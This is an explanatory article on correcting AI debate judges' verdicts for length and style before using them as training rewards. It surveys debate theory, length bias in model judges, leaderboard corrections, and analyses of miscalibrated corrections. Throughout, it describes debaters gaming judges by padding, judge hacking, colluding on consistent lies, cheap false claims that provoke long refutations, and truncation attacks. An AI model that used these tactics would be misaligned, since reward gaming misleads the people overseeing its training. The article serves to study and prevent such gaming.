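# Style-adjusted judge verdicts as a training reward for AI debaters

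## How a debate verdict becomes a reward, and why style is corrected

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, who decides which one won. The judge may be a person or a language model, and usually knows less than the debaters. In training, the judge's decision is also the reward, and a learning algorithm uses it to make the debaters produce arguments like the winning ones more often.

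Judges respond to more than the argument. Language models acting as judges tend to favour the longer of two texts, and formatting sways human readers as well. A debater trained on such verdicts can therefore raise its reward by padding its arguments. One proposed remedy is to estimate how much of each verdict comes from length or style, subtract that part, and train on the adjusted verdict. As of October 2026, no published run appears to train debaters this way. The closest is a Google DeepMind run of August 2026 that penalised over-long critiques. Most of the evidence therefore comes from leaderboards that correct for style and from ordinary language-model training with length corrections.

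### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic debate game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. Each agent tries only to raise its own probability of winning. The game is constant-sum because one agent gains exactly what the other loses.

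In the running example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point on which they still disagree, without surveying every consideration about every destination.

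The hope for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment. In the analogy, the judge is limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation that stays feasible as problems grow). Perfect play in debate lets such a judge settle any problem in the class PSPACE, while checking answers directly reaches only NP, which most theorists think is far smaller. In the experiment, a fixed classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, three each, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Because both had the same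 number of pixels, neither could win by revealing more.

In this theory, a debate can be short because it follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, while long arguments are usually long because they cover many branches. A debater that lists every point it can think of is therefore playing badly, and a judge who rewards the list moves training away from the intended single-path debate.

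Debaters are trained through self-play. One network, called the policy, plays both sides, so each debater faces an opponent of its own strength that improves as the debater does. Since human judging is slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a second network to predict the human verdict and replace the judge in most debates. This second network is a form of reward model, which learns from preference data to give a text a numerical score. In recent debate training runs, a language model reads the debate and decides who won.

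The learning algorithm can receive the judge's decision as a bare win or loss, or as a degree of confidence. A bare win or loss gives a debater that is behind a reason to gamble, for example by lying. Irving and colleagues therefore considered a graded reward, where the judge gives one side a score *a* between −1 and 1 and the other side gets −*a*. Either way, the result is the raw verdict. Training usually adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model (commonly the policy before training). The penalty limits how far the policy can drift in pursuit of reward, but it doesn't specifically target length.

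One worry is that this reward trains a model to persuade. Irving and colleagues raise this worry and report that their first attempts to fix it made things worse. For example, if both agents were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on lies that fit together, because there is no prior definition of honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium "convincing" will mean subtle arguments and counterpoints instead of "misleading salesmanship", but that depends on what convinces the judge. If a judge rewards something other than the better argument, the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking.

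### Judges and long arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran into one such error early, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two debaters could read the story and argued for opposing answers. The judge saw only the debate and had a tool that marked which quotations really occurred in the story. With debate, a language-model judge reached 76% accuracy and human judges reached 88%. The language-model judge reached 48% with no help and 54% under consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent.

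Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by best-of-N sampling rather than reinforcement learning. They generated N arguments, had a model standing in for the judge score them, and kept the top one. They also had another model criticise each argument and the debater rewrite it. The rewritten arguments won more often than the originals, but they were also much longer, and the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge just favoured longer ones.

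Khan and colleagues held a tournament among debaters instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess system that turns each player's wins and losses into a single number. Ratings rose with the word count. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones, and they list this verbosity bias first among four faults of their language-model judges.

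The tournament doesn't fully isolate the bias. A 300-word argument has room for more quotations than a 100-word one, and verified quotations were the only hard evidence the judge had, so some of the rise may be deserved. Feedback from human judges hints at the same thing, since 56% of the 16 who filled in a form found longer debate arguments easier to judge. Khan and colleagues write that separating the bias from argument quality is difficult.

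To remedy this, they asked debaters for 100 words, rejected arguments under 70 or over 150, and truncated when too few valid samples remained. This limit caps the advantage without measuring it, and one debater may still write twice as much as the other. Length is also not the only concern. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of language-model judges in alignment benchmarks, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete metrics of alignment.

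A statistical correction starts by estimating the bias. The length coefficient, b, is how much the judge's log-odds for a debater rise with each extra 100 words when content is held fixed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so 50% is 0 and 73% is about 1.) Because b has to be estimated from data, the correction uses an estimate, b-hat. The adjusted verdict is the judge's log-odds minus b-hat times the difference in length, in hundreds of words. In an invented example, b-hat is 0.3 and the judge gives a 65% chance to a debater who wrote 200 words more than the other. The judge's log-odds are 0.62 and the correction is 0.6, so the adjusted log-odds are 0.02, or about a 50% chance.

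### How evaluation corrects for style

The methods for estimating such a coefficient come from chatbot leaderboards. On AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, a chatbot and a fixed baseline (GPT-4 Turbo) answer the same 805 instructions, and an evaluator, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a different prompt changes the win rate. The baseline scores 50% against its own ordinary answers by construction. It scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

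Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences. With a fixed baseline it comes to:

P(chatbot preferred) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γₓ )

The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. θ is the chatbot's general strength relative to the baseline. Δ is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out at large values, because extra length should matter less and less once an answer is already much longer. φ does the work of b. In the last term γₓ stands for the difficulty of instruction x and ψ for how strongly that difficulty affects this chatbot. Once the regression is fitted, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero:

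length-controlled win rate = 100 × the average over instructions of logistic( θ + ψ · γₓ )

After the correction, a model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two sides still turns a 60% win rate into 40%. A debate reward would need the second property to stay constant-sum. The correction also narrowed the gap between the baseline model's win rates with the concise and detailed prompts, to 41.9% and 51.6% respectively.

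Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Length balancing averages the win rate separately over cases where the chatbot wrote more and cases where it wrote less. In the table, gameability is the normalised spread of a model's win rate across concise, ordinary and detailed prompts.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Points gained by truncation attack |
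|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is encouraging, but it is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. Both correlations are with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, and human voters also like long answers. The correction may therefore not have removed the whole effect of length, even with a correlation of 0.98.

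The last column matters most to anyone who wants to train on a corrected score, because every correction introduced a weakness that the raw win rate does not have. The attack cuts GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then coincide with very short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then added a regularisation term that discourages large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to general strength before length. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, with no perceptible effect on honest entries.

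There were also signs on the leaderboard that developers had already been optimising for length. After the correction, the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard procedure for training a policy against a reward model). A June 2023 version of GPT-4 that gave fairly short answers rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the evaluator's bias, though the data don't prove it.

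Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, corrects its human votes in a similar way, a change LMSYS announced in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). Visitors to the site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into scores by giving each model a strength and treating the log-odds of a win as the difference between two strengths. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe style control, which adds terms to that regression for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

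GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the rankings, below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had smaller effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational. If better answers also tend to be longer, the regression may attribute some of the effect of quality to length. For instance, a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better. Randomised trials could separate the two effects, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run some.

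Arena still uses style control, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the features it corrects for. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new way of collecting votes introduced two more biases, which Arena corrected in May 2026: one favoured the model on the left of the screen, and the other favoured models from the same organisation as those in the earlier turns of the conversation. According to an August 2025 entry, Arena had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned the search leaderboard to the plain regression while it studied the difference. If a style coefficient from chat does not carry over to search, there is little reason to expect one to carry over to debates.

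### From a leaderboard to a reward

All these corrections use a regression that runs after the models have answered, so they don't change the answers. When the verdict is used as a reward, each update makes the policy write more of whatever scored well. The next batch of debates then differs from the batch used to estimate b-hat, so the estimate can become outdated during training.

Leaderboards also face some of this optimisation pressure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmarks become more susceptible to distortion as their role grows, and Dubois and colleagues warned that length may stop predicting human preference once developers optimise against the metric. But the pressure acts on a leaderboard only when somebody releases a new model, whereas in training it acts at every step. The policy will find the equivalent of the truncation attack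 if that raises the reward.

Irving and colleagues considered adjusting verdicts for a different bias. Because the debater who speaks second may have an advantage, they suggested borrowing komi from Go, where one player gets a fixed number of extra points to offset the order of play. A length correction is also a handicap, but debaters control how much they write and not when they speak. A debater's best response to the correction depends on how far b-hat is from b, and on what else sways the judge. If longer arguments no longer raise the reward but bold type or a confident tone still does, optimisation can shift to those, a problem known as bias substitution.

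Dubois and colleagues proposed that others try their correction in RLHF. There are three places where a correction can enter training:

- The score: subtract the estimated effect of length from the verdict, or charge for excess words, before the number reaches the learning algorithm.
- The reward model: train it to represent length and quality separately, and use only the quality part as the reward.
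- The preference objective: where the policy learns directly from pairs of better and worse texts, with no separate reward model, put a length term into the loss function.

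## What analysis predicts when the adjusted verdict is the target

A small mathematical model can show what a debater would learn from an adjusted verdict. It treats the judge's log-odds as the sum of a quality term and a length term. Its results are derived from stated assumptions with invented numbers, so they show which mistakes a correction is prone to, but not how large those mistakes would be in a real training run.

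### The linear verdict model

Let q be the difference in quality between A's argument and B's, and let d be A's length minus B's, in hundreds of words. Then:

judge's log-odds for A = q + b · d

adjusted log-odds for A = q + (b − b-hat) · d

Quality, q, here includes everything that affects the judge's verdict except length. A falsehood that the judge believes counts towards q just as a sound argument does, so even a perfect length correction leaves the judge's other errors in the reward.

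Suppose B has the slightly better argument, with q = −0.3, and b is 0.4. A writes 350 words and B writes 150, so d is 2. Length adds 0.8 to A's log-odds and brings them to 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of winning with the worse argument. The result after correction depends on b-hat:

| b-hat | Adjusted log-odds for A | A's win probability | Gain in log-odds per extra 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
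| 0 (raw verdict) | 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.33 | −0.2 |

An estimate of 0.6 is wrong but still gives the right winner in this debate. For training, the last column matters more. Each extra 100 words changes the adjusted log-odds by b − b-hat, plus whatever those words add to the quality of the argument. If b-hat is too low, at 0.2, training encourages padding, because a debater gains by keeping a passage that makes its argument slightly worse, as long as the damage is below 0.2 per 100 words. If b-hat is 0.6, the correction is too strong and encourages terseness, since the debater gains by cutting a passage that would have improved the argument by less than 0.2 per 100 words.

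The KL penalty limits how far either tendency goes. Suppose speech lengths under the reference model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, and training changes only the mean. The KL divergence is then half the square of the shift, measured in hundreds of words. If the reward is the adjusted log-odds and the KL coefficient is β, the best shift is (b − b-hat) / β, also in hundreds of words. If b-hat is too low by 0.2 and β = 0.1, speeches grow by 200 words on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for any feature of a Gaussian policy, with the shift equal to the feature's weight in the reward divided by β. The drift is proportional to the error in b-hat, so a rough correction is better than none if its error is smaller than b.

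The correction also needs a judge that reports a probability. A bare win corresponds to infinite log-odds, which no finite length term can offset. If the judge reports only a winner, the trainer could sample the verdict several times and use the share of wins.

### Why self-play hides the problem

In self-play, one policy writes both sides, so the average of d is zero and the average win rate is 50%, whatever the policy has learned about length. A model that starts padding its answers on AlpacaEval makes them longer relative to a fixed baseline, whereas in self-play the opponent starts padding too.

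With the same error of 0.2 and β of 0.1, both debaters end up writing 200 extra words, so neither has an advantage, and each incurs a KL penalty of 0.2. Both would be better off if they both went back to their original length, but a debater that did so alone would lose 0.4 in log-odds and save only the 0.2 penalty.

A trainer who looks only at win rates or average length differences would see nothing wrong. Average speech length during training would show the change, as would matches against a frozen earlier copy of the debater. But longer speeches can also be better, so neither check proves that the extra words are padding.

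Individual debates still differ in length, which leaves some data for estimating b. But if every speech reaches the word limit, d is zero in every debate and no regression can recover b. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a related concern about length-controlled AlpacaEval. The length correction relies on having at least some long and some short answers from every model, a condition called positivity in causal inference. One model in that paper wrote 1,883 characters more on average than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which may have left too little overlap. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers, and a debate trainer could do the same for a fraction of the speeches.

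### When extra words carry evidence

The definition of b holds content fixed, but content is seldom fixed in data from real debates. Suppose b is still 0.4 and 100 words of evidence add 0.3 to the quality of an argument. If all the extra words in the fitting data carry such evidence, the judge's log-odds rise by 0.7 with every extra 100 words, and the regression gives a b-hat of 0.7.

A debater that now adds 100 words of new evidence gains 0.3 for quality and 0.4 from the judge's bias but loses 0.7 to the correction, for a net reward of zero. Adding 100 words of padding gains only the 0.4 from bias, so the net reward is -0.3. If only half of the extra words had carried evidence, b-hat would be 0.55, and the net rewards would be 0.15 for evidence and -0.15 for padding.

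In both cases evidence scores 0.3 higher than padding of the same length, so a debater with a fixed number of words would still learn to fill them with evidence. But a debater that can choose its length would lose the reason to write another 100 words when it has more evidence to give. That could be harmful in a setup like the one Khan and colleagues used, where verified quotations were the judge's only hard evidence.

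Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. In a debate, evidence affects the verdict directly and also by making the speech longer. The correction should remove only the effect that length has with everything else held fixed, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a regression coefficient is not in general such an effect. Identifying one requires either an intervention or strong independence assumptions, and preference data don't justify those assumptions.

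*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes two ways people respond to a scoring rule. Improvement changes the outcome the rule is meant to predict, while gaming changes only the prediction. Adding evidence is improvement and padding is gaming, but both add words, so a single length coefficient can't separate them.

The problem already occurs in evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a rank correlation of 0.18 between response length and sycophancy score across 1,200 responses. In one category of prompts the correlation reached 0.55. Judges may have scored longer responses higher because of their length, or longer responses may have contained more flattery. In another category the correlation was −0.16 because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive, which suggests that length bias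 is not the whole explanation. The audit could not separate the two explanations and recommends a study that holds length fixed by design.

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), style training changed both the length of the model's answers and how often a detector found disclosures in them. Because training had caused the change in length, adjusting for length would have removed part of the effect under study. The researchers instead instructed models to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap in disclosures that style training had produced. They concluded that length was sufficient to produce most of the gap, but did not conclude that training had produced it through length. They also avoided truncating answers to control length, because a cut could remove a disclosure at the end of a sentence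 and create the effect they were testing for.

For debate, a trainer could have a model restate the same speech at two lengths without adding content, and show the judge both versions against the same opposing speech. The change in the judge's log-odds per 100 words would estimate b directly. The trainer would have to check the restatements, because a longer version may explain a point more clearly, which is a real gain in quality. Telling debaters to write more would give a less reliable estimate, since they would probably use some of the extra room for evidence.

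### Refitting b-hat as debaters change

A trainer has good reason to re-estimate b during training, because the length effect is unlikely to be linear. Dubois and colleagues built a flattening curve into their regression for that reason. If 100 extra words add 0.6 to the log-odds of a 200-word speech but only 0.1 to those of a 600-word speech, an estimate from short early debates will over-correct long later ones. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward with a similarly curved effect. Changing only the average of the data used for fitting moved the estimated coefficient from −1.4 to 1.0. The correction improved the policy with the first estimate but made it worse with the second.

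Refitting on ordinary debates can overestimate b. Suppose each debater has a varying number of 100-word passages it could include, and their values to the argument are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The true b is 0.4, and the trainer starts with the right correction. Debaters therefore include every passage, and the average passage adds 0.3 in value. A least-squares fit of the judge's log-odds on the length difference then gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

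Debaters trained against an estimate of 0.7 drop every passage worth less than 0.3. The remaining passages are worth 0.45 on average, so the next estimate is 0.85. The one after that is 0.925, and the estimates approach 1.0, where even the best passage earns nothing. The debates get shorter each round, although the judge's bias has not changed. The regression output would not reveal the mistake, because each estimate fits its own data well.

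In this example each new estimate equals 0.5 plus half the previous one. Research on performative prediction studies such loops, where a deployed model changes the data used to train its successor. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a stable point as a model that is optimal for the data it brings about, and retraining reaches such a point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), states precisely that retraining converges if the sensitivity of the data to the model is smaller than the ratio of the loss function's strong convexity (its minimum curvature) to its smoothness. Such a condition guarantees only that the estimates settle, and here they settle at 1.0, two and a half times the true value.

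Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives formulas that apply directly to the example. He assumes that the average outcome has a component that doesn't depend on the model, with strength α, and a feedback component proportional to the deployed prediction, with coefficient r (a letter used here to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient). If each refit also carries a penalty δ on large predictions, then:

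new estimate = (α + r · old estimate) / (1 + δ)

The sequence converges to α / (1 + δ − r) when |r| is below 1 + δ. In the debate example, α and r are both 0.5. Two successive refits are enough to detect the feedback. The estimate rose by 0.3 and then by 0.15, and the ratio of the second step to the first is r. This ratio could serve as a warning sign during training, although Hardt notes that it no longer identifies r if the environment also changes over time, as it would when debaters learn new tactics.

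Even then the trainer would not know b. Hardt's method recovers a component of 0.5, which in this example is 0.3 from the supply of evidence plus half of b. A penalty of δ = 0.75 would lower the limit to the correct value, 0.4, but the trainer would need to know that value already to choose the penalty. Restating current speeches at two lengths avoids the loop, because the content stays fixed whichever passages the debaters have learned to include.

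*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) proposes another solution. It studies a decision-maker who publishes a scoring rule and people who put effort into changing their own features to score better. An ordinary regression rewards visible features that correlate with hidden causes of the outcome. Once people change a visible feature without changing the hidden cause, the correlation breaks and the rule fails. The paper therefore has the decision-maker experiment by publishing several rules to different groups and observing the real outcomes.

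In debate training, that would mean training copies of the debater with b-hat at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and keeping the value that most often leads the judge to the right answer on questions with known answers. This avoids having to estimate b and measures what the trainer cares about, but it requires several training runs. Shavit and colleagues' proofs assume linear outcomes and quadratic effort costs, and there is no particular reason to expect debaters to meet either assumption.

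### Charging for one's own length or for the difference

A simpler scheme than the adjusted verdict subtracts b-hat times the debater's own length and ignores the opponent's. On the log-odds scale, A's rewards under the two schemes differ by b-hat times B's length. If both debaters write at the same time, A can't influence that amount, so the two schemes give the same best responses.

The difference correction and the own-length penalty still differ in the total reward. The difference correction keeps the game constant-sum, because B gains whatever A loses. Under the own-length penalty, both rewards fall as the debate gets longer, so the debaters share an interest in short debates.

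When debaters take turns, A can influence how much B writes, and the schemes come apart. Suppose A can add a false claim of 100 words that would be worth 1.2 if B left it unanswered. B needs 300 words to refute it, and the refutation removes its value completely. The speeches are otherwise equal, and b is 0.4. Replying is the better choice for B in every case below. A's reward, compared with not making the claim at all, is then:

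| Scheme | b-hat = 0.4 | b-hat = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference correction | 0 | +0.6 |
| Own-length penalty | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Under the difference correction, each 100 words of B's reply adds b-hat to A's reward. If b-hat is accurate, the added reward only cancels the judge's bias towards B's longer speech, and A gains nothing. But A gains from making a false claim if b-hat is too high, even when B fully refutes it, because the refutation makes B's reply longer. Confounding with evidence pushes b-hat up, so trainers should watch for debaters that make many claims that take little effort to draw out long replies.

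The own-length penalty removes that tactic but adds another distortion. A's reward still includes the judge's bias in favour of B's long reply, so A loses reward by raising anything that takes long to answer, including honest objections. Which scheme is safer depends on how accurate b-hat is and on whether short attacks that need long answers are more often honest or dishonest.

A fixed penalty subtracted from the win probability can't suit both even and lopsided debates, though some trainers may find it easier to apply. When b is 0.4, an extra 100 words raises the win probability by about 0.1 in an even debate, but by only about 0.03 when the debater already has a 90% chance. A penalty of 0.1 is therefore about right in the first case and more than three times too high in the second. Applying the correction to the log-odds before converting them to a probability avoids this problem.

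### Formal definitions of reward hacking

An imperfect correction leaves a gap between the adjusted verdict and the quality of the argument. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when such a gap can be exploited. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected reward under a proxy, the imperfect measure used in training. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

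J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, it is unhackable. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

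Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small variation of it), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one rates every policy the same. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear measures point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

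The theorem covers a single agent in a finite environment, so applying it to debate requires holding the opponent fixed and capping speech length. Language models normally give every possible next token a nonzero probability, and the set of all such policies is open. An adjusted verdict is therefore hackable if b-hat is 0.38 when the true value is 0.4. The adjustment leaves 0.02 per 100 words uncorrected, so padding that lowers quality by 0.01 per 100 words still raises the adjusted log-odds by 0.01.

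That example also shows how strict the definition is, since a loss of 0.01 would hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They conclude that trainers have to limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation.

The KL penalty limits optimisation. A word limit restricts the policies and bounds the damage, although the set of policies it allows is still open. Khan and colleagues used limits of 70 to 150 words, so two arguments could differ by at most 80 words. With b at 0.4, even the raw verdict could then favour the longer argument by at most 0.32 in log-odds, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even debate from 50% to 58%.

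*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. On this definition, a debater that pads a little while also learning to argue better has not hacked the reward, because it would have to end up worse than it started. This test is more practical for a correction meant to make debate training useful, but passing it doesn't show that the correction helped.

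### Bias substitution

The adjusted verdict corrects for length, but judges also respond to other style features. Suppose the reward contains two style features, length with weight 0.4 and emphasis with weight 0.3. Under the reference model, they are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Training shifts their means, and the KL divergence from the reference model is half the sum of the squared shifts. Assume for now that the policy can't improve the quality of its arguments.

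With a KL budget of 0.5, the squared shifts can add up to 1. The best policy shifts length and emphasis in proportion to their weights, so length moves by 0.8 and emphasis by 0.6. If a perfect correction removes length from the reward, the whole budget goes to emphasis, and the debater becomes more emphatic, with a shift of 1.0 rather than 0.6.

The result changes if the trainer fixes the KL coefficient instead of the budget. A coefficient of 0.5 gives the same starting point, because 0.4 / 0.5 is 0.8 and 0.3 / 0.5 is 0.6. After the correction, emphasis stays at 0.6, but the policy moves less, and its KL divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

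However, a fixed coefficient can still act like a fixed budget if rewards are rescaled to a constant spread, a step called whitening that many training setups include. Lamparth and colleagues show that dividing the reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as changing the KL coefficient. In the example, removing length cuts the reward's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3. Whitening then scales up the remaining reward, which raises the emphasis shift from 0.6 to 1.0, as with a fixed budget. A trainer could therefore cause substitution through a normalisation step unrelated to style.

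Allowing the policy to improve its arguments makes the picture less bleak. Add an independent quality feature with weight 1 and keep the budget at 0.5:

| Reward | Quality shift | Length shift | Emphasis shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Length removed | 0.96 | 0 | 0.29 |

Most of the freed budget now goes to quality, so the harm from substitution depends on how much the debater can still improve its arguments. The harm would be greatest late in training, or on questions where good arguments are hard to find.

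Correlated features change the result even with a fixed coefficient and no whitening. In the Gaussian case that Lamparth and colleagues solve, removing a feature with weight a shifts another feature by −ρa / β, where ρ is the correlation between the two under the reference policy. In the two-feature example with β = 0.5, the correction lowers the emphasis shift from 1.0 to 0.6 if longer speeches tend to be more emphatic (ρ = 0.5), and raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 if shorter speeches tend to be more emphatic (ρ = −0.5). A negative correlation is plausible for confidence because hedging adds words, and Lamparth and colleagues measured a rise in expressed confidence when they penalised length in ordinary language-model training.

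They classify corrections by whether the true reward rose or fell after training and whether the policy shifted towards another spurious feature. Substitution, in their sense, is such a shift without any gain in true reward. Over-correction is a fall in true reward without such a shift. This can happen because the coefficient is too large, in which case subtracting only part of the estimated effect helps. It can also happen because length carries real information about quality, in which case a smaller correction generally doesn't solve the problem. Training with several partial corrections can help distinguish these two causes.

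Testing the correction on existing data can't replace these measurements. Subtracting b-hat times length sets the fitted length coefficient to zero on the data used for fitting, so a test for length bias on the same data is guaranteed to pass. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing four cases that share the same test data, rewards and correction and differ only in the reference policy. The correction works without side effects in the first case, works with a side effect in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and over-corrects in the fourth. Every score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each test item.

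They also prove that measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on the trained policies' outputs is enough to tell the cases apart. In debate training, the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers could stand in for the true reward, and counts of emphatic phrases and expressions of confidence could measure the other spurious features. This check covers only the features somebody thought to measure. The proofs also concern a policy that answers a prompt once for a fixed reward, whereas a debater faces an opponent that changes during training.

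## Experiments that subtract length from the reward score

The simplest correction adjusts the score without changing the judge or reward model that produces it. Researchers have tested this in ordinary training, where a model answers each prompt alone and a reward model scores the answer. The results are relevant to debate because most reward models, like Arena's rankings, use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. Subtracting a length term from each score therefore has the same form as subtracting a length difference from a judge's log-odds.

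### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the effect of ordinary training was due to length. They used PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by user votes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

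They then sorted the answers into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains among answers of similar length made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer answers. Stack's figure is probably higher because its answers started close to the length limit.

In the next experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

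R* = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer is L tokens long, with L set to 156 on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. Language models simulating human annotators compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
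| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on a learned reward. But length alone does not explain the annotators' preferences, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-trained answers and did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

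A debate trainer could run the same control by rewarding some debaters only for reaching a target length. If these debaters helped the judge as much as debaters trained on verdicts did, the second group would have learned little from the verdicts beyond length.

### Linear length penalties

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop the growth in length. One of their methods adds a linear term to the score:

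R′ = R + (1 − length / N) · σ

Here σ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, and N is a reference length close to the starting average. N is 100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD, so an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by one σ on WebGPT, half a σ on Stack and two σ on RLCD. The size of the penalty depends on how long answers usually are and how much rewards vary, and the formula includes no estimate of the reward model's bias.

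On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty failed to converge, meaning the reward did not rise. Penalising only the length beyond a threshold led to similar failures. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won 44% of comparisons with the model trained without a penalty. The starting model won 37% against the same model, so training with the penalty kept roughly half of the improvement. The simulated annotators may favour longer answers, which would make the penalised model look worse than it was.

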